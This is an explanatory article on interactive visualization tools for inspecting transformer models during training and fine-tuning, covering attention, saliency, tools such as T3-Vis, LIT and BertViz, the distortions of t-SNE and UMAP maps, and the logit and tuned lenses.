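# Interactive visual tools for inspecting transformer models during training and fine-tuning

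## What is there to inspect inside a transformer, and why are loss curves not enough?

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into vectors, revises them layer by layer, and uses the result to make a prediction. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Interactive visual tools for inspecting transformers display the numbers a model computes and let a person select, filter and compare them. Researchers use these tools while training a model, or adapting a trained one to a new task, to find out what the model has learned and why it makes mistakes.

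### From text to prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. The easiest way to see its parts is to follow a few words through it. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the words "Data visualization empowers". The tool is for teaching rather than research, and it runs GPT-2, a small, older language model from OpenAI, in a web browser.

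A tokenizer first splits the text into words or pieces of words called tokens, here "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. The vector for "em" initially encodes only the fragment and its position, but in later layers it also depends on the surrounding words.

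In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so it makes some sense to speak of a single hidden state that changes with depth.

Attention is the part that most visual tools display. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and then computes

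softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens as rows, and d is the length of one key vector. Row a, column b of QKᵀ is the dot product of token a's query with token b's key: a score for how well the two match. The softmax function works on one row at a time. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

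GPT-2 allows a token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the row for "em" has three candidates. Suppose their scores, already divided by √d, are 2 for "Data", 1 for "visualization" and 0 for "em" itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model sets the score of the later token "powers" to minus infinity, so its weight is exactly 0. The head's output for "em" is then 0.67 times the value vector of "Data", plus 0.24 times that of "visualization", plus 0.09 times that of "em".

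The division by √d strongly affects the attention weights. In the original model d was 64, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 would come from dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, "Data" would get more than 0.999 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where training signals become extremely small.

Since every head has its own matrices, the same token can attend to different tokens in different heads. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) illustrates this with the sequence "when was gegeen the emperor", in which each head distributes the attention of "gegeen" differently over the other words. The layer joins the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by one more matrix. A word that receives high weight in several heads therefore has more influence on the result than a word that receives it in only one.

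After the last layer, GPT-2 converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The program uses a sampling rule to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

GPT-2 is a decoder model, which processes text from left to right and generates more of it. Today's large generative models work the same way. BERT, the Google model for which researchers built many of the early inspection tools, is an encoder model. It represents each token using the words on both sides, which helps with tasks such as classification but makes it poorly suited to generating text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special classification token in front of every input and uses that token's final hidden state as a summary of the whole sequence. A classifier's decision passes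 through that one vector, so it is an obvious place to start inspecting BERT. A decoder makes a new prediction at every position, and each one may need its own explanation.

Even a small transformer produces more numbers for one short text than anyone can read through. The smaller of the two BERT models, which is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 100 tokens, it produces 144 tables of 100 by 100 attention weights, or 1.44 million numbers, as well as 1,200 hidden states of 768 numbers each.

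### Loss, gradients and checkpoints

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to improve its predictions. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 0 if it gave 1. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), the difference between two models' losses is the extra information per token that the worse model needs to encode the same text.

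For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working from the output back towards the input. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The training program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that researchers can reload the model as it was at that moment.

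Most models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues used books and Wikipedia articles totalling about 3.3 billion words. They selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative ones. Devlin and colleagues added a single new output layer and updated all the weights. Each of their results took at most an hour to produce from the pretrained model on one Google Cloud TPU.

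### What an average hides

The usual way to follow training is to plot the loss on training and held-out data against the number of steps. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) found such line charts almost everywhere. They are popular for good reason, since they show whether the network is learning and when it has begun to memorise its training data, and they make two runs easy to compare. But the survey also notes that a single number "abstracts away much of the subtle and interesting features" of the network.

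Loss curves are not enough partly because an average loss doesn't show which examples a model gets wrong. Suppose one run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on one example and 0.1 on another, and a second run does the reverse. Both runs have an average loss of 1.20, but they fail on different examples.

Something milder happens in practice. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, five times on each of 13 tasks and changed only the random seed. They measured accuracy rather than loss, but accuracy is an average too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was about 85% and hardly moved between runs, yet two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. That may sound harmless. It means that about one in six of a run's errors was an error the other run did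 not make. On WiC, where the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68%, two runs disagreed on 21% of the items, and the share of unshared errors was about a third. (One of the paper's more dramatic figures should be set aside. For the paraphrase task MRPC it gives an accuracy of 90%, but only 52% of items that both runs of a pair got right. Two runs that are each right on 90% of the items must overlap on at least 80%.)

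Disagreement on scattered examples could be noise near the decision boundary. Reliance on different cues is more serious, and the best-known demonstration is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that contain the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A run at 0% judged every such pair to be an implication, as one would expect from a model that treats shared words as sufficient evidence. Even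 the best runs were only modestly above chance, but the runs still differed widely in ways the standard test did not reveal.

The difference also appears in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later work showing that the runs that did better on word-overlap pairs and the runs that relied on overlap lie in separate basins of the loss landscape.

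Pretraining poses a similar problem. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. After the loss had levelled off near that minimum, further training still improved the models' accuracy on later tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary text, because models trained on real corpora do not get as close to the minimum. Loss can still be a useful guide. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered versions of the text had lower loss than the baseline and higher average accuracy over five benchmarks. Loss tracked accuracy less closely among those seven, where the most accurate model had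 only the third-lowest loss.

A smooth curve can hide the timing of learning as well. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on every output token separately. When they grouped tokens with similar loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit in the sum. No group matched the skill of carrying a one, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. They then split each token's loss further, according to the directions in which the weights had moved, and found a group with 97% carries. Over a third of the groups they found this way improved abruptly when the average curve was already flat. Their largest model had 40 million parameters, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, so it is not practical for large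 models in its current form.

Better tests can catch some problems that loss curves miss. A test set revealed the problem with the 100 BERTs without any visualization. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used a test that reversed the associations between tokens and their roles to separate models that had learned a rule from models that relied on token statistics. But someone has to suspect a particular shortcut before they can write a test for it. Borrowing another data set for the same task may not help, because *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found the same types of shortcut in different question-answering data sets. Tests also miss anything that doesn't affect outputs, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points to earlier findings that trained models can encode answers that never appear in what they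 produce. The main reason to look inside a model is therefore that it may suggest what to test for.

### Computation with a person in the loop

This way of working is called visual analytics. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) defines it as automated analysis combined with interactive visualisation, used to understand large and complex data and reach decisions about them. Both parts are necessary, because a person can't make sense of a static plot of 1.44 million attention weights, and an algorithm that reduces them to one score has the same weakness as the loss. In visual analytics the computer reduces the data to something a person can take in, the person notices a pattern and forms a hypothesis, and a further computation checks it. With a sentence-pair model, a researcher might notice that several heads link identical words across the two sentences, suspect that the model relies on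 overlap, and then count its errors on pairs with high overlap. According to VisMaster, a user who starts from visual exploration has to confirm the resulting hypotheses by automated analysis, which is the easiest step to skip because a striking picture already feels like a result.

What a user can learn also depends on how much data is on the screen. With one example, the display can show details about single tokens, such as which words a head connects or which words pushed the prediction towards the wrong label. Hohman and colleagues note that many experts keep a private collection of familiar examples for this and use them much as programmers use unit tests. But one example may be atypical. A view of the whole data set, such as a map with one point per document, shows groups and outliers that no single example could reveal. However, it shows little about how the model reached any one answer,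 and if it averages too much, it is as coarse as the loss curve. A useful tool therefore has to let users move between the two views. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) built *T3-Vis*, a tool for training and fine-tuning, around this distinction. They sorted the questions it should help answer by whether they concern one example or the whole data set, and by whether they come up before, during or after fine-tuning.

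## What does an interactive inspection tool consist of?

An inspection tool has to extract numbers from a model, display them, and let a person move between the displays. T3-Vis is a good example because its designers described how they turned what researchers wanted into an interface.

### What researchers wanted to see

Li and colleagues began by interviewing five researchers in natural language processing. They asked an open question: if a visualization tool could speed up your fine-tuning work, what would you like to see and explore? They combined the answers with a review of the literature and arrived at five requirements:

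- **Hidden states.** Users can explore the vectors that the model holds for the data.
- **Attention.** Users can look for linguistic or positional patterns in each head's attention weights.
- **Head importance.** Users can see how much each attention head matters for the task, and what happens when they prune it, that is, remove it from the model.
- **Saliency.** Users can see how much each input token contributed to a particular output.
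- **Training dynamics.** Users can find examples by the role they played in training, such as ones the model never learned.

Five people is a small sample, and Li and colleagues don't say which requirements came from the interviews and which from the literature. All five requirements match techniques that others had already published. The list may therefore reflect what tools could show in 2021 as much as what people most needed to know.

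The designers then turned the requirements into nine questions. Some are about the data, such as which examples are outliers, which are mislabeled, and what additional data could make the model more robust. Others are about the model, such as which heads matter for the task, what they do, what changes when a head is removed, and whether a prediction depends on specific parts of the input.

Li and colleagues assign five of the nine questions to a single display, a two-dimensional map of the data. One of the five, about the patterns that attention heads show, seems to be assigned there by mistake, since those patterns appear in a different display. Much of the tool's usefulness therefore depends on how far users can trust the map.

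### The four views

T3-Vis has four linked views, so a selection in one changes what the others show.

The projection view gives an overview as a scatterplot with one point per example, typically a document. It has two layouts. The first maps the hidden states at a chosen layer using t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar vectors close together on a plane. Neighbouring points are usually documents that the model represents similarly, but the axes have no meaning. In the second layout, the Data Map, one axis shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct label over the epochs (passes through the training data) so far. The other shows how much that probability varied between epochs.

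The colour of the points shows a further variable, which users pick from a menu. Categories, such as the true or predicted label, appear as different hues, and continuous quantities, such as the loss, appear as weaker or stronger shades of one colour. Users can also filter the points with a slider for continuous quantities and a menu for categories, for example to keep only the documents labelled as business that the model classified as sport.

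The data table lists the text and true label of every example, and any filter in the projection view applies to it too. It is the simplest of the four views, but users need it to see which example each point in the projection represents.

The attention head view is a grid with one block per head, arranged by layer. The smaller BERT model has 144 blocks. In one mode, each block shows the head's importance score, which is estimated from the gradient of the loss. A stronger background colour means a higher score. In the other mode, each block is a small heatmap of the head's attention weights. Both modes can show either an average over the whole data set or the values for one selected example.

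The fourth view shows a single example, with each token of the text in its own box, along with the true label and the prediction. If the user selects a head in the grid and clicks a token, the shading shows how that head distributes the token's attention over the text. If the user clicks an output instead, the shading shows saliency. The same colours can therefore represent either quantity, so users have to keep track of which one they are looking at.

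T3-Vis comes with two ways to compute saliency. The simpler one multiplies the input by the gradient. If xᵢ is the vector of token i and y_c is the model's score for class c, the saliency of the token is

(∂y_c / ∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

Suppose a token's vector has only two numbers, 2 and −1, and their gradients are 0.3 and 0.1. The saliency is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5. This estimates how much the class score would fall if one replaced the token's vector with zeros. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which is only roughly true of a network with many layers.

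The second method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

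The two methods can disagree. Li and colleagues say that checking whether either is faithful to the model is outside the scope of their paper, because users can plug in their own method.

Two more controls are important for people training a model. A comparison mode shows scatterplots of two checkpoints or two layers side by side. Users can also prune a head by hovering over its block in the grid and clicking a close icon, and T3-Vis then shows the effect on the selected example. This can reveal whether one prediction depended on the head, but it is weak evidence of how pruning affects overall accuracy, because a head that makes no difference to one document may be essential for the next.

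### What the tool stores and what it computes on demand

A script prepares the data for each checkpoint before anyone opens the interface. In the documentation of the code, Li and colleagues list three required files:

- one importance score for each head;
- one attention matrix for each head, averaged over the data set;
- for every example, its coordinates on the map at each layer, its position on the Data Map, and any attributes that users may want for colouring, such as the loss.

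A fourth, optional file holds the model's weights. The demonstration uses a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The demonstration has four sets of files, one for the pretrained model and one for each of three epochs of fine-tuning.

T3-Vis computes attention weights and saliency scores for an example when a user selects it, rather than storing them. The server runs a forward pass to get the prediction and attention weights, then a backward pass to get the gradients for saliency.

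Li and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid saving such data for every example. The smaller BERT model produces 1.44 million attention weights for a text of 100 tokens. Saving them for 10,000 such texts would mean storing 14.4 billion weights, or about 58 gigabytes per checkpoint at four bytes each. The averaged matrices take up less than 6 megabytes, however many texts there are. Recomputing the weights for one text is quick with a model of this size, though the server has to keep the model loaded. Computing on demand also makes pruning practical, because 144 heads have too many possible combinations to store results for each. The script has to compute the map in advance, however, because t-SNE needs the hidden states of all the examples together.

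This division limits what users can see. Each entry in a stored attention matrix is the attention between two positions, such as the fifth and sixth tokens, averaged over all the texts. A head that always attends to the next token will still produce a clear diagonal line, but a head that links repetitions of the same word will look blurred because the repetitions occur in different places in each text. Users have to look at single examples to find such a head. The stored map and scores also don't change after pruning, so they still describe the full model.

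Li and colleagues write that the projection is the only extra computation that T3-Vis adds to training, because the other values come from forward and backward passes that training needs anyway. That seems slightly optimistic, because they calculate head importance from the loss on held-out data, and ordinary training does not run a backward pass on held-out data.

### From a misclassified point to a diagnosis

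Colleagues of the designers tried the tool on a BERT-based model that sorts texts from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, to find out why the model made mistakes.

The researchers started in the projection view, where they filtered by true and predicted label to find misclassified texts. On the t-SNE map, misclassified texts far from the clusters of correctly classified ones were often mislabeled. The researchers therefore focused more on errors inside the clusters, which were more likely to be caused by the model. They also used the Data Map to pick out texts with low confidence and low variability, which the model had misclassified in epoch after epoch.

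They then opened the selected texts in the single-example view and used the input-gradient method to see which words counted towards each topic. The model had put one Business & Finance text, about jobs available in Michigan, under sport. The saliency map highlighted "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player" in the text's list of job titles. The researchers concluded that the model had focused on misleading details that had little to do with the overall topic.

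The diagnosis is plausible, but only the saliency map connects the error to the job titles. The projection view helped the researchers find the error, and reading the text was enough to confirm it. Li and colleagues write that the model "attended to" the job titles, but the evidence they describe comes from gradients, not attention weights. An obvious check would be to replace the three titles with others, such as "accountant", "plumber" and "nurse", and see whether the prediction changes, but they report no such test. They also don't say how many of the errors were of this kind, so it is hard to know whether the problem was common enough to be worth fixing.

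Their second diagnosis is even weaker. A text about entertainment named two actors, but the saliency map highlighted other words. The researchers took this as a sign that the model lacked background knowledge. But the names could also have low saliency if the model knew the actors and still relied on other words. The researchers suggested that future models could use encyclopedic knowledge and information about how a text is organised. Either change would take a lot of work, and a few highlighted words are too little evidence to justify it.

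*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT, which lets users check a saliency map by editing an example and running the model again. In one case, a BERT model correctly classified "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and the saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" instead made it mildly positive. Both edits support the saliency maps, though only for this one sentence.

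### How the early tools differ

Li and colleagues compared T3-Vis with earlier tools in a table with eight columns: data set, embeddings (here meaning hidden states), head importance, attention, training dynamics, interpretations (saliency and similar methods), pruning, and comparison. T3-Vis has ticks in all eight columns, LIT in five, InterpreT in four, exBERT in three, and BertViz in one.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, the most specialised of these tools, which shows attention for one input at a time. Users can view thumbnails of all the heads at once, open a single head, or inspect the individual numbers in the query and key vectors that produce an attention weight. It suits someone who already has a sentence in mind and wants to see how the heads process it.

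exBERT adds a way to interpret hidden states. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, take the hidden state of a selected token and search a body of text, with grammatical labels on every word, for the 50 tokens with the most similar vectors. In their example they hid the word "escape" from BERT and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for matches to the gap. At an early layer, the matches were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the". From layer 6 on they were mainly verbs. A map would have shown the gap as a point among other points, whereas the search results come with words and labels that a person can read.

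*InterpreT* (Lal, Ma and colleagues, 2021) is closer to T3-Vis. It also extracts data and runs t-SNE before the user opens the interface, but each point on its map is a token, not a document, and users can follow it from layer to layer. Like T3-Vis, InterpreT has a grid that summarises every head, but its numbers describe the attention weights themselves, for example how uneven they are or how well they match the grammatical relations in a sentence. A head can score highly on such a measure and still contribute nothing to the task.

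LIT has the broadest range of functions for examining a finished model. Users can edit inputs, generate variants automatically, calculate accuracy on any subset of the data, and compare two models side by side. Tenney and colleagues describe it as an evaluation tool that is not directly useful for monitoring training, and they report that in 2020 its interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

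| Tool | What the user sees | What it shows about heads | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | one input | attention weights, queries and keys | the input text |
| exBERT | one input and similar tokens from a corpus | attention weights | the input text, including hiding a token |
| InterpreT | a data set, with a point per token | attention weights and statistics about them | neither inputs nor model |
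| LIT | a data set, with a point per example | attention weights | any input, by hand or automatically |
| T3-Vis | a data set, with a point per example | attention weights and loss-based importance | the model, by pruning heads |

The tick counts are a poor basis for ranking the tools, because Li and colleagues drew up the comparison themselves in 2021 and its columns closely follow their own requirements. A column for editing inputs would have given a tick to LIT but not to T3-Vis as they describe it, and a column for searching an annotated corpus would have done the same for exBERT. Their description of LIT as relying on failed examples is also debatable, since Tenney and colleagues began the case with the gangster film by looking up 56 sentences containing "not", all of which the model had classified correctly.

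T3-Vis added support for fine-tuning itself, with a display of training dynamics and a button for pruning heads. None of the papers on the other four tools describes either feature. Li and colleagues argued that their nine questions apply to any transformer and any task, though some members of their focus group expected the tool to work best for classification, where the map tends to show clearer clusters.

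The T3-Vis code appears to be unmaintained. In March 2026 the repository had no releases, and Li and colleagues had left up a notice that their 2021 paper was "to appear" and that more examples were coming soon. The code may still run, but anyone who wants to try it should expect to update the software it depends on. T3-Vis was one of three projects in a University of British Columbia thesis, Li (2022), *Effective techniques of combining information visualization with natural language processing*. The group then built a separate tool with its own code, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* as a response to the earlier tools' focus on encoders.

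LIT has fared better. Google's PAIR team, which now calls it the *Learning Interpretability Tool*, has extended it to images and tables, with examples for generative models. BertViz, the narrowest of the five tools, is also still being updated. Its latest change was on 8 January 2026, according to RepoPi, a site that tracks code repositories.

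## What can a picture of hidden states show, and what does it distort?

A hidden state in the smaller BERT model is a list of 768 numbers, and reading them tells a person little. Tools make hidden states visible in two main ways. A projection draws many hidden states as points on a plane, with similar ones close together, while a lens converts a single hidden state into words from the model's vocabulary. Both methods discard most of the information in a hidden state.

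### From hidden states to a map

A document has one hidden state per token, but T3-Vis draws one point per document, so it has to reduce many vectors to one. For a BERT classifier, the final vector of the classification token is an obvious choice. Li and colleagues' later tool for generative models instead averages the hidden states of all the tokens. If a text of three tokens has the hidden states (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), its average is (2, 2). A text whose three tokens all have the hidden state (2, 2) has the same average, so both texts get the same point. Such averages tend to reflect what a long text is about and can easily obscure a single decisive word.

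t-SNE then turns the distances between these vectors into neighbour probabilities. For document i, the probability of document j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the vector of document i, and the sum runs over all the other documents. Suppose there are three others, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ is 1. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, so the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Anything much farther away than the nearest neighbours barely counts.

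The width σᵢ differs from document to document. The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each document should have (1.7 in this example), and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the probabilities match it. A document in a sparse region gets a large σᵢ and a document in a crowded region gets a small one, so both end up with about the same effective number of neighbours. This adjustment removes most of the information about density before t-SNE positions the points.

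Next, t-SNE averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of documents, which gives one value pᵢⱼ per pair. It gives every document a position yᵢ on the plane and computes a matching value from the distances there:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. Finally it moves the points, a little at a time, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of values:

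Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to this sum, while a pair with the two values swapped subtracts 0.02. Pulling true neighbours apart therefore increases the sum considerably. Placing points that are not neighbours close together increases it only indirectly, because the q values have to add up to 1 and a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others. The procedure stops at a local minimum, so a different starting position can produce a different map.

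UMAP links each point to its k nearest neighbours in a weighted graph. It then searches for a layout whose own graph matches, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a comparison of the two methods, attributes their main difference to how UMAP builds the map rather than how it models the neighbour relations.

### Neighbours, gaps and outliers

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) collects findings from earlier benchmarks and user studies on seven tasks that analysts carry out on such maps. t-SNE and UMAP are suited to finding a point's neighbours, finding clusters, and spotting outliers. They are poor guides to the distance between points, the distance between clusters, how well classes separate, and how dense a cluster is. Two older methods do better on those four tasks: PCA, which keeps the directions in which the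 data vary most, and MDS, which tries to reproduce the distances themselves.

Analysts often don't follow this advice. Of the 136 visual analytics papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for the unsuitable tasks, and 44% didn't explain the choice of method. Three of the 12 researchers they interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize an alternative. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that analysts commonly read meaning into the gaps between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances. Li and colleagues, who design these visual tools, describe UMAP as a method that "preserves the global structure", a claim that Jeon and colleagues found in other papers and call "not always correct".

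Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give an explanation for why the gaps are so unreliable, which the small example above can illustrate. Adding 100 to each of the three squared distances changes the distances from 1, 2 and 3 to about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest document was three times as far away as the nearest and is now only 4% farther. But every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Making the same change to every pair in a data set leaves t-SNE with exactly the same possible maps.

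The effect on clusters is easiest to see with the silhouette score, which for each point is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means strong separation, and 0 means almost none. If all distances within clusters are 4 and all distances between them are 5, the score is 0.2. After adding 100 to the squared distances it is 0.04, and the map doesn't change. Bergam and colleagues prove that the score can be arbitrarily close to zero behind the same picture. They also built such an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original. In another test they took 200 points that were all equally far apart, altered the squared distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different maps.

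Clusters on a t-SNE map can reflect real groupings even when the map exaggerates them. The impostor data keep every point's neighbours in the same order, so the grouping is still there but much fainter. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so a method that ignores such an addition can sometimes recover a real pattern from noisy data. But a wide gap on the map between "business" and "sport" is not evidence that the model separates the two topics strongly. Preliminary tests by Bergam and colleagues suggest that UMAP has much the same weakness, though a single badly placed point disturbs it less.

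The two papers disagree about outliers. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map can't place a point much farther from the remaining data than about three times the width of that data, however extreme the point really is. In practice the gap was seldom more than a fifth of that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Both findings can be true, because a map may correctly show that a text does not belong to the cluster beside it and still hide how unusual the text is, or mix a whole group of unusual texts in with ordinary ones.

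One of their experiments resembles what T3-Vis does. They took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and used RoBERTa to compute a vector for each. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters on the t-SNE map intact, so a viewer could hardly have told that a third of the points lay far outside the data. Adding 220 points designed to sit close to most of the articles halved the map's silhouette score. Because these points were designed to do damage, the experiment shows how a map can fail but doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary data.

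In the T3-Vis case study, misclassified texts far from the clusters were often mislabelled, but a text's distance from the clusters is a weak clue to a wrong label. Its neighbours are a better clue. For example, a text labelled "business" among sport texts is worth checking. Li and colleagues report that some members of their focus group worried about the information lost in projection, and agree that the effect of this loss on analysis needs further study.

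### Checking a pattern before believing it

The easiest check is to rerun the projection with a different random seed or perplexity. A cluster that disappears was probably not worth explaining, but one that persists may not be either. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the maps are extremely stable but fit noise. It cites a large American genome study that drew criticism for a UMAP of its volunteers coloured by self-reported race, because the crisp clusters were an artefact of the method.

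Better checks use the original vectors. For a suspected label error, one can find the ten nearest neighbours in all 768 dimensions and count how many share the label. For a suspected cluster, one can compute the silhouette score or plot the matrix of distances between all pairs, either of which would have exposed the impostor cells. A PCA plot beside the t-SNE map shows large distances and extreme outliers more accurately, but it reveals clusters less well, so a group missing from it may still be real. Jeon and colleagues also point to newer projections such as densMAP, which preserves density better than UMAP, and UMATO, which better preserves distances.

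Even a cluster that passes all of these tests shows only that the model gives two sets of texts different vectors. The difference might reflect the texts' topic, length or punctuation, and the map doesn't show which.

### Reading a hidden state as words

A lens does supply names. In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist took the step that turns GPT-2's final hidden state into a prediction, applied it to the hidden states of earlier layers, and called the method the logit lens. It has four steps:

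1. Take the hidden state hₗ of one token after layer l.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities.

In one line, this is

softmax(LayerNorm(hₗ) W)

Suppose the normalised state is (1, −1), and the columns for "Rome", "Paris" and "Madrid" are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A viewer would label this cell "Rome".

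Because each layer adds an update to the hidden state, the final state is hₗ plus the updates of all later layers. The logit lens shows what the model would predict if those later updates were zero.

That assumption often fails. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. The lens was also biased towards certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

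Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the later updates may not average out to zero, in which case the logit lens leaves out a constant contribution that the final layer normally receives. Second, layers encode information differently, so decoding an early layer with the final matrix can give misleading results. A few dimensions with very large values can appear at one layer and not at another, and even without them the pattern of variation changes gradually with depth.

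Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the hidden state before decoding it:

softmax(LayerNorm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) W)

The vector bₗ replaces the missing constant, and the matrix Aₗ translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues train only Aₗ and bₗ, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. People who fine-tune models can reuse a lens. One trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

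The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. In one example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a model completes a prompt about "the best of times" with "worst". Under the logit lens, the parts of the model that produce this word become readable only at layers 9 to 11. Under the tuned lens, one unit promotes "worst" at layer 3, and another at layer 5 decodes to "opposite".

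A trained lens could rely on patterns that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing directions from the hidden states of a Pythia model. Directions that strongly influenced the lens also tended to strongly influence the model (rank correlation 0.89), which is reassuring.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a lens fitted to the final output may hide the steps in between. If a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, the lens's training rewards it for showing "Austin" as early as possible, but not for showing "Texas", the intermediate step a researcher studying the computation would want to see.

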